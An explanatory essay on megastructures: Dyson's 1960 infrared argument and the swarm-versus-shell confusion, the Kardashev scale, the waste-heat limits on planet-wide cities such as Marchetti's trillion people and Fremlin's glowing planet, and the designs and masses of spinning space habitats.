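# Dyson swarms, ringworlds and planet-wide cities: megastructures as long-run futures for a civilisation

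## What are megastructures, and where did the idea come from?

A megastructure is an artificial structure, or a coordinated set of structures, on the scale of a planet or larger. Nobody has built one. The idea first appeared in science fiction, which is also the source of many of the names. Since 1960, a small technical literature on megastructures has developed in physics and astronomy.

Most proposals start from how little of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts (the solar luminosity), and the Earth catches roughly one part in two billion of it. A civilisation that wanted more energy or more room than one planet offers could find both around its own star, if it could turn planets, moons or asteroids into structures with far more surface area.

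### The main kinds

The least exotic of these megastructures is the planet-wide city, or ecumenopolis, a single connected urban system that covers a whole planet. The Greek town planner Constantinos Doxiadis coined the word in the 1960s for what he thought cities would eventually grow into. Like any city, its purpose is to house and employ a great many people.

A spinning habitat is a hollow vessel in space, usually a cylinder, sphere or wheel, that spins so that people on its inner wall feel weight. It gives them somewhere to live without a planet. The Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill published several designs in 1974. They are kilometres across, not thousands of kilometres, so one alone hardly qualifies as a megastructure, but a few million together would.

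A ringworld is a solid band around a star that spins fast enough to hold people, soil and air against its inner face. Larry Niven invented it for his novel *Ringworld* (1970). According to the website Centauri Dreams, his ring has the diameter of the Earth's orbit and a width of 1.6 million kilometres. It is meant to provide living space, and these dimensions give it about three million times the surface area of the Earth.

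A Dyson sphere is any artificial material around a star that captures much of its light, whatever the material's shape. It is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson (1923–2020). Its main purpose would be to collect energy, though it might also provide living space. Some writers reserve the term for a complete ball, but the astronomer Wright (2020), who reviewed the literature, sensibly uses it more loosely because the objects are hypothetical.

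A solid shell is a single rigid sphere with the star inside. Fiction writers prefer this version, probably because at the Earth's distance from the Sun its inner surface would have about 550 million times the area of the Earth. A Dyson swarm also catches the star's light, but with many separate objects, each on its own orbit. These could be solar collectors, habitats or a mixture.

A Dyson bubble consists of thin reflectors that hover above the Sun instead of orbiting it. Each reflector, called a statite, is light enough for its size that the push of sunlight balances the pull of gravity. Sunlight and gravity both weaken with the square of the distance, so a statite that balances at one distance balances at every other, and only its mass per unit of area matters. For a perfect mirror near the Sun, the figure is about 1.5 grams per square metre, compared with 80 for office paper. A bubble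 is attractive because it needs very little material to catch or redirect a lot of light. Centauri Dreams' *Stability of Interstellar Big Dumb Objects* (2026) describes recent work by the engineer Colin McInnes, who pictures the bubble as a constellation of discs.

### Stapledon's light traps

The idea of surrounding a star with artificial worlds is older than any physics paper on the subject. In 1929 the crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined people living permanently in space in hollow globes ten miles across, made mostly from asteroids. In 1937 the British philosopher and novelist Olaf Stapledon described similar worlds in his novel *Star Maker*. His advanced races build globes of artificial metal and transparent "adamant", some no larger than a small asteroid and others larger than the Earth, with machinery beneath the outer skin that draws power from sunlight. They arrange these globes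 in concentric rings around their stars, with scores in the inner rings and thousands in the outer. Eventually a "gauze of light traps" surrounds every solar system in the galaxy, and the galaxy grows dim.

This is a Dyson swarm in all but name, but the motive is very different from the one Dyson would later give. Stapledon's saner worlds find a point beyond which more people and more material development no longer benefit them, and they stop there. When the most advanced of them later call for ten thousand times as many inhabited worlds, it is because they want a greater variety of minds, and the older planets object that sheer numbers do not matter to the spirit.

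Dyson openly acknowledged Stapledon's influence. In *The Dyson sphere*, which Web of Stories recorded in 1998, he named Stapledon as one of his favourite writers and as the source of the idea of taking planets apart. At 93, he said in Glass Bead's interview *The Way of the Pacific* that if the Dyson sphere had to be named after anyone, it should be Stapledon.

### Dyson's argument of 1960

Dyson gave astronomers a reason to care about the idea. In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison had proposed that astronomers listen for radio signals from other civilisations. Dyson told Glass Bead that he had asked Morrison what they would do if the aliens did not want to communicate. He published his answer in *Science* in June 1960, in a report about a page long.

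In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, Dyson argued that any civilisation astronomers observed would almost certainly be millions of years old and far ahead of ours, because industry develops over a few thousand years at most and stars last for billions. He supposed that such a civilisation would have expanded to the limits set by "Malthusian principles", after the economist Thomas Malthus, who held that population grows until it reaches the limit of its means of support. Dyson used the Solar System as a model to estimate those limits. In 1960 humanity drew its materials from the Earth's biosphere and used energy at a rate that he "generously" put at 10²⁰ ergs per second, or 10¹³ watts. The Solar System could in principle supply the mass of Jupiter, 2 × 10³⁰ grams, and the entire output of the Sun, 4 × 10³³ ergs per second.

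Dyson expected readers to balk at this, and used some arithmetic to argue that it was "not absurd". Growth of 1 percent a year for 3,000 years multiplies population and industry by 10¹². (Strictly, that takes about 2,780 years, and growing from 10¹³ watts to the full output of the Sun takes a little over 3,100.) Pulling Jupiter apart against its own gravity and rearranging the pieces would take about 10⁴⁴ ergs, which the Sun radiates in 800 years. If the mass of Jupiter were spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, it would amount to 200 grams per square centimetre, a layer two or three metres thick. The Earth's mean distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres, is one astronomical unit (AU), so the sphere would have a radius of 2 AU. He thought such a layer could be comfortably habitable and could hold all the machinery for using the sunlight that fell on it.

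Dyson found it remarkable that these quantities, which have no obvious connection, fit together so well. He concluded that within a few thousand years of starting to industrialise, any intelligent species should occupy "an artificial biosphere which completely surrounds its parent star".

The arithmetic holds up, give or take some rounding (Jupiter's mass over that area comes to nearer 180 grams than 200). But it shows only that a shell could be built in the given time. Dyson's claim that this "should" happen depends on the Malthusian premise of steady growth for thirty centuries, which he assumed, "barring accidents", and did not defend. Jupiter is also nearly all hydrogen and helium, so only a few percent of that layer could be solid building material, and a civilisation could use 800 years of the Sun's total output to take the planet apart only if it had already built something to collect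 that energy. Dyson was more careful than many of his readers, writing "I do not argue that this is what will happen in our system", only that it may have happened elsewhere. Decades later, interviewed by Morris in *Maker of Patterns*, he called his remarks on building a shell "only order-of-magnitude estimates".

### Waste heat, and where to look

The proposal to search for megastructures assumes much less than the account of how they would be built. Whatever a civilisation does with starlight, whether running factories, growing crops or performing calculations, the energy ends up as what physicists call waste heat. Storing some of it only delays this. In the vacuum of space, a structure can shed heat in bulk only as radiation, and if heat arrives faster than it leaves, the structure grows hotter until the two rates match.

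The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the temperature at which the balance settles. A perfectly black surface of area A at absolute temperature T radiates a power

P = σAT⁴

where σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Take a black sphere of radius r that absorbs the whole solar luminosity L. Its inner face radiates too, but that radiation only lands on another part of the inner face, which absorbs it again, so the sphere as a whole loses heat from its outer face alone. The outgoing power must equal L, the area is 4πr², and therefore

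T = (L / 4πr²σ)^¼

At 1 AU the sphere has an area of 2.81 × 10²³ square metres, and each square metre must radiate 1,361 watts. Dividing by the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, σ, and taking the fourth root gives a temperature of 394 K, or 121 °C. At 2 AU the same power spreads over four times the area, so the temperature falls by a factor of √2 to 278 K, about 5 °C.

A sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun (1 AU) would be hotter than boiling water, so Dyson's choice of 2 AU, which he did not explain, makes good sense for a habitat. The Earth stays temperate at 1 AU because it catches sunlight on a disc but radiates heat from its whole surface, which has four times the disc's area, and because it reflects nearly a third of the light.

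Temperature also determines the wavelength at which a black body shines most strongly. In microns (thousandths of a millimetre), this is about 2,898 divided by the temperature in kelvin. The Sun's surface peaks at half a micron, which is visible light, while a sphere at 278 K peaks at 10.4 microns, well into the infrared. Dyson therefore told astronomers to look for dark objects about the size of the Earth's orbit, at 200 to 300 K, radiating as much power as the stars hidden inside them but at wavelengths around 10 microns. Telescopes of the day could begin the search because the Earth's atmosphere is transparent between 8 and 12 microns. They probably couldn't scan the whole sky, so he suggested starting with visible stars that gave off more infrared than expected. This excess might appear if the builders had run short of matter and left gaps, or if they had enclosed one star of a pair.

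Hiding from such a search would be hard. A larger sphere is cooler, but its temperature falls only with the square root of its radius. A civilisation that wanted its heat to blend into the 2.7 K cosmic background radiation would need a sphere with a radius of about 20,000 AU, or a third of a light year. The method also doesn't require the aliens to send signals or know that anybody is looking.

### How a swarm became a ball

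Dyson used the phrase "artificial biosphere" to mean a place to live. According to the computer scientist Bradbury (1999), in *HISTORY*, the misunderstanding began within weeks, when a reporter for *Science News* called it a ball. Physicists then objected that no such ball could exist.

Dyson answered the letters in *Science* the same year. He wrote that a solid shell or ring around a star was "mechanically impossible", and that he had in mind a "loose collection or swarm of objects traveling on independent orbits". Wright notes that Dyson also said in the reply that the infrared glow does not depend on how or why anybody built the swarm, and that finding such a glow "would not by itself imply that extraterrestrial intelligence had been found". FirstPrinciples reports that McInnes showed in 2025 that rings and shells can stay in position in some two-star systems, which slightly qualifies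 Dyson's "impossible".

Bradbury defends Dyson by pointing out that he took care never to write "sphere" in the original paper. The noun is indeed absent, but the paper does describe "a spherical shell revolving around the sun", of uniform thickness and lit from the inside, so a reader who pictured a ball was not being especially careless. Dyson told Glass Bead that he had never described such an object and had "simply used the wrong words". Of these two claims, the second seems more accurate.

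People continued to imagine Dyson's proposal as a solid sphere. Bradbury relates that in 1985, 25 years after Dyson's letter, the astronomer Michael Papagiannis told a conference on extraterrestrial life that he had proved Dyson spheres impossible, perhaps without knowing that Dyson agreed with him about solid ones. In a 1992 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, the starship *Enterprise* is trapped inside a solid Dyson sphere. Dyson enjoyed the episode. "It's all nonsense, but it makes for a laugh", he said in a 2007 interview that the ethnographer Ghodsee later published in full in *In Memoriam*. In the same interview he blamed Niven's *Ringworld* for the name "Dyson sphere", but Wright traces it to a 1964 paper by the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, six years before the novel.

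Popular accounts often say, with some basis, that Dyson meant the whole idea as a joke. Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022) quotes him calling the sphere "a little joke" and saying that people become famous only for things they do not think are serious. It dates the interview to 2008, though the conversation appears to go back to 2003. In a 2018 magazine interview, which Farber forwarded to a mailing list in *Time to Speak About the Gods??* (2018), Dyson said "it's a joke actually".

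He was laughing at the idea that "biosphere" meant a big round ball, which he called rubbish. Looking for the infrared radiation, he said, was "a serious proposal", the same words he had used to Ghodsee eleven years earlier. He was also laughing at himself, because when the satellite IRAS made the first infrared survey of the sky, it found huge numbers of objects that fitted his description, and they were young stars still wrapped in warm dust.

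Dyson's work in the 1960s also suggests that the proposal was not a prank. After the report and the letter, he published a longer paper in 1966 on the engineering of very large structures in space and the dismantling of planets, in which he hoped that nobody who found a candidate would "rush to the newspapers". He seems to have been serious about looking for waste heat, but he was modest about the construction and thought the idea of a solid ball was silly. In old age he also lost some faith in the search itself. He told Morris that the argument was "correct and uncontroversial", but conceded to Glass Bead that it was "not a good way to look for aliens" because dust and habitats glow alike.

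Dyson also did not see the sphere as a goal for humanity. When Nadis asked him in 2019 whether people should work towards a "Type II" civilisation, he said he preferred "lots of little expeditions", like those of the Polynesians who settled the Pacific in canoes (*Freeman Dyson on Human Space Settlement*, Nadis 2020).

### The Kardashev scale

Type II comes from a scale that Kardashev set out in the same 1964 paper that gave Dyson's sphere its name. He was interested in radio signals and how strong a transmitter a civilisation could run, so he ranked civilisations by the power they use. A Type I civilisation uses about 4 × 10¹² watts, close to the Earth's level in 1964. Type II uses the whole output of its star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Type III uses the output of a galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts. A complete Dyson sphere is the obvious way to reach Type II.

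The steps between these types are enormous and uneven, and the scale has no room for anything in between. The American astronomer Carl Sagan repaired this in 1973. He set the types exactly a factor of 10¹⁰ apart and fixed Type 1 at 10¹⁶ watts, which gives a continuous formula for a civilisation that uses P watts:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Writers who use the fractional version generally switch from Roman to Arabic numerals, and Wright approves. Many popular accounts use yet another definition of Type I, in which a civilisation captures all the starlight reaching its planet. For the Earth that is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts.

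Humanity's position therefore depends on whose scale one uses. According to readers' notes on the online copy of Dyson's paper, world energy use was 1.8 × 10¹³ watts in 2013, and it is now close to 2 × 10¹³. That is five times the threshold for Type I by Kardashev's own definition. On Sagan's scale it gives K = 0.73, but because the scale is logarithmic, this is only one five-hundredth of the power needed for Type 1. It is about one part in nine thousand of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

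On Sagan's scale, the Sun's full output rates 2.06. If energy use grew 1 percent a year, as Dyson assumed, humanity would reach Sagan's Type 1 in about 620 years and would be using the Sun's entire output about 2,450 years after that.

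## How large could a planet-wide city grow?

A growing civilisation would reach a planet-wide city before any other megastructure, because it needs no spacecraft and more than half of the world's people already live in towns. The Greek planner who named it expected tens of billions of inhabitants. Other writers have suggested a trillion, and one of them sixty million billion, at which the planet would be hot enough to glow.

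### Doxiadis's network

Doxiadis (1967), in *Ecumenopolis*, started from the history of cities. For thousands of years they were small and fixed, usually behind walls, and a person could walk from the edge to the centre in under fifteen minutes. From the seventeenth century they spread beyond their walls, absorbed nearby villages and began to merge, as the cities between Boston and Washington have done. Doxiadis expected this process to continue until nearly all large cities belonged to one network in the late twenty-first century. Population would then reach its limit, and the city would stop growing. He and his colleague John Papaioannou later wrote a book about it, subtitled *The Inevitable City of the Future* (1974).

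In his network, broad urban regions would fill the plains and coasts, where there is water, and narrower strips along the main transport routes would join them. Forests, farms and wild land would lie between them. Fast traffic would run in tunnels, and people would live in neighbourhoods about 800 metres long and 400 to 500 wide, small enough to cross on foot. The planning scholar Bromley estimates in *Blending globalism, long-term futures, and historical sensitivities* that the scheme would have left about half of the world's land wild.

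Doxiadis considered a planet covered in identical prefabricated skyscrapers and rejected it as inhuman. Fiction has since given his word "ecumenopolis" roughly that meaning. The best-known example is Coruscant, the capital in *Star Wars*. Kanai (2023) describes it as a city of three trillion people on more than 5,000 levels, where one mountain top is the only place to see the ground. These fictional cities are sparsely populated for their size. If Coruscant is the size of the Earth, it has about 5,900 people per square kilometre, much like London, and each of them has most of a square kilometre of floor. Trantor, the city-planet in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* (1951), has 40 billion people and is less crowded than England.

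Doxiadis's estimates of the land his city would need shrank over time. Kanai reports that in 1962 he forecast 50 billion people by 2100, with 98 percent of them in towns covering 48 million square kilometres, a third of the world's land. Five years later he forecast 20 to 50 billion people and limited settlements to a fifth of the habitable area. His early-1970s essay *Marriage between Nature and City*, which a blog reposted in 2019, gave cities and heavy industry 2.5 percent of the land, farming 10.5 percent and wildlife, in varying degrees of purity, 82 percent. Part of this fall probably reflects what he counted as city. He was also worried about food. Doxiadis (1975), in *The Ecological Types of Space That We Need*, pointed out that towns spread mostly over plains, which usually have the best soil, so a careless world city would build over its own farmland.

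He was right that people would move to towns. The UN expects 68 percent of people to live in them by 2050, and Kanai puts the figure for 2100 at perhaps 85 percent. But his population forecasts, which Bromley calls "surreal", were far too high because he extrapolated growth rates from the 1960s, when they were close to their peak. The UN's 2024 projections have world population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, a fifth of his highest figure. One person in four already lives in a country whose population has peaked, according to RICS, the surveyors' professional body.

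Buildings and streets now cover between half a percent and one percent of the land, depending on the definition. That area would have to grow at least thirtyfold to cover a third of the land, as Doxiadis forecast in 1962. *Hotspots of disagreement across global urban land projections until 2100* (van Vliet, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that published projections differ widely, but none of the usual ones comes near a third. In Africa, which may gain two billion people by 2100, a middle-of-the-road scenario reported in the magazine Eos adds 193,000 square kilometres of urban land, well under one percent of the continent.

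### A trillion people

In *On 10¹²* (1978), the Italian physicist Cesare Marchetti asked what technology could keep a trillion people comfortable indefinitely. He wasn't forecasting that population, which the report's preface calls "intentionally unrealistic". He concluded that extensions of known technology would be enough, and repeated this conclusion in a journal article, *10¹²* (1979).

A trillion people come to 2,000 per square kilometre over the whole Earth, including the sea, or about five times the density of the Netherlands in the 1970s. Marchetti put two-thirds of them on floating platforms. He wanted to build on only a tenth of the surface and leave the rest wild, so the cities would be about as dense as central Paris. Each would be a single three-dimensional structure under one roof, with ten million to a hundred million people in each cluster.

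Farming could not feed that many people. If the land were shared out equally, each person would have about 150 square metres, less than a tenth of the cropland now used per person. Marchetti therefore proposed microbes that live on hydrogen and make protein and fat from carbon dioxide, ammonia and mineral salts. Nuclear power would supply the hydrogen by splitting water. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy, and he allowed 500 to cover losses.

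He gave each person 10 kilowatts: 6 for manufacturing (including food), 2 for transport, 1 for communication and computing, and 1 for heating and cooling. That is roughly what an American used at the time and four times today's world average, and he expected better machines to get ten times as much out of each watt. The total is 10¹⁶ watts, exactly Type 1 on Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale. Uranium from seawater would last a thousand years at that rate. His claim that the system could keep running indefinitely after that depends on reactors that can burn other elements, which nobody has built.

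Everything else has to be recycled. Water is the easiest, because rain alone would supply each person with about a tonne a day. Materials are harder. Marchetti assumed a stock of 100 tonnes per person in buildings and machines. Losing one percent of that each year would mean replacing a trillion tonnes a year, about ten times what the world now extracts. His manufacturing budget would cover a tonne of new aluminium or magnesium per person per year, enough to replace losses of about one percent but not much more.

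The city would have even less margin for error with carbon. A trillion people would breathe out about 73 billion tonnes of it a year, seven times as much as humanity now releases by burning fossil fuels. If the microbes take that carbon back out of the air, the cycle closes. Marchetti also suggested feeding them on paraffins, which come from petroleum. Carbon dioxide in the air would then rise more than ten times as fast as it does today.

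Kanai argues that a city covering the Earth would collapse under its ecological footprint, mainly because of its demand for land and fresh water. This is a good objection to any city that lives off its surroundings, as every existing city does. It is weaker against Marchetti's cities, which would take in only energy and give out only heat, but nobody has yet run even a small settlement this way.

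### The heat balance

Recycling doesn't remove heat, which a planet has to radiate into space just as a Dyson sphere does. The Earth receives a global average of 340 watts of sunlight per square metre, reflects about 30 percent of it and absorbs about 240 watts. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a black surface radiates 240 watts per square metre at 255 K, or −18 °C. The Earth's surface averages 288 K because greenhouse gases absorb much of the outgoing heat and send part of it back down.

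Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, fold the greenhouse effect into a single factor, τ, and add a term Q for the heat that people release per square metre:

240 + Q = τσT⁴

Dividing this by the same equation without Q removes τ and gives the new temperature T in terms of the old one, T₀:

T / T₀ = (1 + Q/240)^¼

Marchetti's trillion people would release 10¹⁶ watts of heat over the Earth's 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so Q is about 20 watts per square metre. Adding this to the 240 watts per square metre that the Earth absorbs from sunlight multiplies the heat it must radiate by 1.083. Temperature varies as the fourth root of the heat radiated, so it rises by a factor of 1.020. That 2 percent rise is 5 K on the planet's radiating temperature of 255 K, and nearly 6 K on the surface temperature of 288 K.

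This leaves out feedbacks that make real climates more sensitive, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. Doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts per square metre, and the usual central estimate is that this eventually warms the surface by 3 K. If the response stayed proportional, 20 watts per square metre would eventually warm it by about 15 K.

Balbi and Lingam estimate that today's waste heat amounts to 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. Even Doxiadis's 50 billion people, at 10 kilowatts each, would release about 1 watt per square metre and warm the planet by 0.3 K before feedbacks.

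Marchetti recognised this problem and proposed making the Earth more reflective. The ground receives about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, so reflecting another ten percentage points would remove about 20 watts per square metre. He called this "a very easy operation". But the increase has to average ten points over the whole planet, and he wanted nine-tenths of it left wild. If only the built-up tenth were altered, its reflectivity would have to rise by a hundred points. Even perfect mirrors floating on dark sea would raise it by only ninety, and the air would absorb some of the reflected light. His proposal could therefore offset nearly all the heat from a trillion people, but not at the 50 kilowatts per person that he thought might be feasible.

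### Fremlin's glowing planet

The heat balance also limits population. If engineers blocked out the Sun entirely and held the Earth at its present temperature, it could shed 240 watts per square metre of human waste heat, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts in total. The limit would then be 12 trillion people at 10 kilowatts each, or 1.2 million billion at 100 watts each, which is about what a resting body gives off. The larger figure is a little over two people per square metre.

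The British physicist John Fremlin had reached nearly the same figure in *New Scientist* in 1964, though TIME described his tongue as "only halfway in his cheek". He started with 3 billion people, doubling every 37 years, and asked what would limit their growth. For the first 260 years they could feed themselves by killing off land wildlife, farming all usable land, giving up meat and harvesting the sea efficiently. Replacing marine life with plankton would allow three more doublings, to 3,000 billion people in 2334. Giant mirrors in orbit could then warm the poles for farming and feed five times as many, although the mirrors would also add to the heat. Beyond that, people would live on food synthesised from minerals and waste, including their own dead, until the population reached a million billion, or two people per square metre.

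Heat became a problem only at that point. Fremlin's solution was to let the outside of the city get hot. He imagined 60 million billion people, 120 to the square metre, living in air-conditioned buildings of 2,000 storeys with an outer skin glowing orange-red. The population would reach that size in less than 1,000 years.

An orange-red surface is at roughly 1,000 °C and radiates about 150 kilowatts per square metre, or 1.2 kilowatts for each person below it. Most of this would come from the air conditioning, because heat does not flow by itself from a room at 300 K to a roof at 1,270 K, and even an ideal heat pump would use 3.2 joules of work for every joule it moved. That leaves each person just under 300 watts for everything, including the 100 watts of heat from their own body. This limit helps explain why Fremlin expected the authorities to ration movement.

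He meant it as a warning. He wrote that people were free to choose where to stop, but that they would reach the limit anyway if they did not choose.

### How long growth could last

Balbi and Lingam estimated when a civilisation would reach the limit. They started from energy use in 1800, assumed it grew at a constant rate and set two thresholds. The lower is 6 K of warming, which some ecological models suggest could set off a global collapse of biodiversity. The upper is 42 K of warming, to about 330 K, at which a planet starts to lose its water to space. They conclude that if growth stays at 1 percent a year or more, an Earth-like planet becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start.

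Their equation also gives the time left from now. Waste heat stands at 0.04 watts per square metre, so at an annual growth rate g it reaches a level Q after

ln(Q / 0.04) / ln(1 + g) years

Reaching the lower threshold takes 20 watts per square metre, the same as for Marchetti's trillion people, and the upper one takes about 170. If energy use grew 1 percent a year, humanity would cross the lower threshold in about 620 years, as it reached Type 1, and the upper one in about 840. At 2 percent, the average since 1800, it would take about 310 and 420 years.

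The American physicist Tom Murphy has made the same argument on his blog *Do the Math* since 2011. He assumed that energy use grows by 2.3 percent a year, which multiplies it by ten every century, and found that the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in about 400 years. The equation above gives 408 years. Murphy also doubts that the economy could keep growing for long after energy use levelled off. Energy would have to shrink to a tiny share of spending, he argues, and a single rich buyer could then corner the supply that everybody needs. This argument is weaker than the one about heat because it depends on how markets and governments would behave.

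Balbi and Lingam estimate that a planet-bound civilisation could reach 0.85 to 0.9 on Sagan's scale before its power use spoiled its planet. This seems to be a slip, because their own formula gives nearly 1.2 for a planet orbiting the Sun. Their two warming thresholds correspond to 1.0 and 1.1. All of these figures are close to Type 1 and far below Type 2.

These are simple models, with one temperature for the whole planet and no change in clouds or ice. But the dates are not very sensitive to the details, because growth is exponential. If the planet could tolerate ten times as much waste heat, growth of 1 percent a year would reach the limit 230 years later.

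### Why the source of the energy matters

The calculation so far assumes that every watt people use adds new heat to the Earth. Fossil fuels, fission and fusion do add heat, because they release energy that would otherwise have stayed locked up, and so does power beamed down from collectors in space. But most of the sunlight collected on the ground would have warmed the Earth anyway. A solar panel adds heat only by absorbing light that the bare ground would have reflected.

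Balbi and Lingam find that perfect panels, which absorb and convert all the light, add heat equal to about 30 percent of the power they produce, because the Earth would otherwise reflect about 30 percent of that sunlight. A more realistic panel, which reflects 10 percent of the light and turns 20 percent into electricity, needs 5 watts of sunlight for each watt it delivers. On farmland, which reflects about 25 percent, this panel adds 0.75 watts of heat per watt of electricity. It adds almost nothing on dark sea and can add 1.5 watts on pale desert sand.

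A fusion plant that drives a steam turbine at 40 percent efficiency releases 2.5 watts of heat per watt of electricity. Beamed power adds a little over 1 watt, allowing for losses in the receiver. Ground solar therefore adds less heat than fusion almost anywhere, but it adds less than beamed power only where the ground is fairly dark.

Solar power also reaches its limit sooner. Giving a trillion people 10 kilowatts each would mean covering about half of the planet, including the sea, with panels of this kind, so nine-tenths of it could not be left wild as Marchetti proposed.

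### Ways out

The simplest way to fit more people within the heat limit is to use less energy per person. At 1 kilowatt each, ten trillion people would produce no more heat than Marchetti's one trillion. But people can't use less than the roughly 100 watts each of their bodies needs, plus the energy needed to produce their food.

Reducing the sunlight that reaches the planet is more drastic. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, shades in space and moving the planet into a wider orbit. To cancel 20 watts per square metre, a shade would have to block about 8 percent of the sunlight, which means covering at least 10 million square kilometres, about the area of Canada. If waste heat kept growing at 1 percent a year, the shade would have to block all the sunlight 250 years later, leaving the planet without plants or solar power.

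Tall towers would add little cooling capacity, because they would mostly radiate heat at each other. The city's cooling depends on the area of the smooth outline around them all. Covering the Earth with towers 100 kilometres high would enlarge that area by only 3 percent, and doubling it would take towers 2,600 kilometres high.

Towers could also help by lifting hot radiators above the water vapour that traps heat near the ground. A radiator at 400 K, or 127 °C, sheds 1,450 watts per square metre. Running ideal heat pumps would produce a quarter of that, leaving about 1,090 watts for the city's own heat. If such radiators covered a tenth of the Earth, they could remove five times the waste heat of a trillion people. This is physically possible, but the towers would need to be 10 to 15 kilometres high, more than ten times the height of any existing building. Growth of 1 percent a year would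 use up the gain in about 170 years.

Apart from stopping growth, the remaining option that Balbi and Lingam consider is to move the heavy users of energy off the planet, where radiators can be built as large as needed. People could also move into habitats in space.

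## How large could a spinning habitat be?

Moving into space would take people's waste heat off the planet and give them far more land per tonne of material than a planet does.

Nearly all of a planet's mass does only one thing for the people on its surface, which is to pull them down. Gravity at the surface of a planet of mass M and radius R is g = GM/R², where G is the gravitational constant, and the area of the surface is 4πR². The mass beneath each square metre is therefore

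M / 4πR² = g / 4πG

Any round planet with Earth's surface gravity has 11.7 million tonnes of matter under each square metre, whatever its size.

A spinning habitat doesn't need mass to give people weight. Its floor pushes them inwards as it carries them round in a circle, and this feels like the ground pushing up on Earth. The habitat must still hold in air, carry soil and stop cosmic rays, but this takes tonnes of material per square metre instead of the millions of tonnes per square metre in a planet like Earth. Earth's shield against cosmic rays is mostly its air, which weighs about 10 tonnes per square metre.

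### O'Neill's cylinders

O'Neill (1974) made this case in *The Colonization of Space*, published in *Physics Today*. He had started the calculations in 1969 as an exercise for keen students in an introductory course, and came to think that the habit of looking for planets to settle was a mental "hangup". He estimated that the asteroids contained enough material for 20,000 times the population of his day, though growth of 2 percent a year would use it all in 500 years.

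His full-size design was a pair of cylinders, each 6.4 kilometres across. He gave the length as 32 kilometres in a table and 16 miles (26 kilometres) in the text. Strips of land would alternate with strips of window along the inside, and mirrors would open and close to make day and night. Each cylinder would turn once every 114 seconds. Cables and a tower would join the two so that their spins cancelled out, which would let the pair keep facing the Sun without thrusters. Farms would occupy a ring of smaller cylinders nearby. The community would hold 200,000 people in comfort and 20 million at most.

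O'Neill based the structure on steel no better than engineers could make in the 1920s. Steel and soil together came to 7.5 tonnes per square metre, of which about 5.5 tonnes would be steel by his formulas. He thought a first model for 10,000 people could be ready by 1988, for about the price of the Apollo programme, and the full-size version by 2008, but nobody has built either.

### NASA's wheel

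In the summer of 1975, a NASA and Stanford University study group spent ten weeks designing a settlement for 10,000 people. Its report is more cautious than O'Neill's article. Because nobody knew how people would cope with conditions very different from Earth's, the group asked for nearly full Earth weight and no more than one rotation a minute, which requires a radius of about 895 metres.

A cylinder of that radius would hold 820,000 people and need 42 million tonnes of aluminium, far more than the group wanted. A torus, which is a wheel with a hollow rim, needed much less material because the tube that holds the air can be narrow even when the wheel is wide. The group settled on a wheel with a radius of 830 metres and a tube 130 metres across. Its structure would weigh 150,000 tonnes. Twenty-five pairs of small spheres would have needed half as much metal, but the group rejected them as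 oppressive to live in.

The shield would weigh 9.9 million tonnes, 66 times as much as the structure. The group had considered a magnetic field instead, but one that stopped only the slower particles would have increased the radiation inside, because the faster ones would knock further radiation out of the structure. A field that stopped nearly all of them would have needed impossibly heavy coils. The group therefore chose 4.5 tonnes of solid material per square metre. This layer was too weak to spin with the wheel, so the wheel would turn inside it at 87 metres per second, with a gap of a metre or two. The group thought this would be manageable in principle but did not study it in detail.

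With the shield, the wheel has a mass of about 15 tonnes per square metre of living area, not counting soil and buildings. A planet has 800,000 times as much mass per square metre.

### How fast people can spin

Human tolerance for spinning sets a lower limit on size. A smaller habitat has to turn faster to give the same weight, and people who turn their heads while spinning fast often feel sick. Globus and Hall (2017) reviewed the experiments in *Space Settlement Population Rotation Tolerance* and concluded that 2 turns a minute should cause little trouble for anyone. Residents should adapt easily to 4 and probably to 6, though visitors might need days to adapt. The radius needed for full Earth weight is 224 metres at 2 turns a minute, 56 at 4 and 25 at 6. If Globus and Hall are right, the 1975 wheel was many times larger than it needed to be.

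Most of the rotation studies had ten or fewer subjects, all adults, and lasted no more than a few weeks. Nearly all took place on the ground in rooms a few metres wide, which probably makes motion sickness worse than it would be in a large habitat. In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, Turyshev (2026) adds a test in which four aviators spent 12 days at 10 turns a minute, and accepts 2 to 4 turns a minute as a sensible range for trials with people aboard. He does not think any of this shows that a child could grow up in a rotating habitat.

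Less than full Earth gravity might also be enough, but there is little evidence. Turyshev describes an experiment in which mice kept their muscle function at two-thirds of Earth gravity but only partly kept it at one-third. Designers who want families on board therefore usually ask for full Earth gravity.

### Linked habitats at Ceres

Janhunen (2020), in *Terraforming the dwarf planet*, points out that O'Neill's free-flying habitats would drift apart around the Sun until a journey between them took months, and that rockets would lose their propellant for good. He proposes attaching the habitats to a single disc-shaped frame in orbit around Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt. He chose Ceres because it has nitrogen for the air. Magnetic bearings would let each habitat spin while the frame stayed still, and people would travel between habitats through tunnels.

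Each habitat would be a cylinder with a radius of 1 kilometre and a length of 10 kilometres, turning once every 66 seconds. It would house 56,700 people, with 2,000 square metres per person and soil deep enough for trees. Two nested floors would share one shield, which would not spin. The habitat's mass would be about 5 tonnes per square metre of living area, with 69 percent in the shield and only 5 percent in the load-bearing structure. At that rate, Ceres alone could supply enough material for a living area about 400 times the surface area of the Earth. Cooling limits the design more than sunlight does, as in a planet-wide city, and allows only one sunlit floor.

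Janhunen's shield has a mass of 7.6 tonnes per square metre and would still let through about 20 millisieverts of radiation a year in the worst case. The 1975 group hoped to reach 5 millisieverts a year with 4.5 tonnes per square metre, which was probably optimistic.

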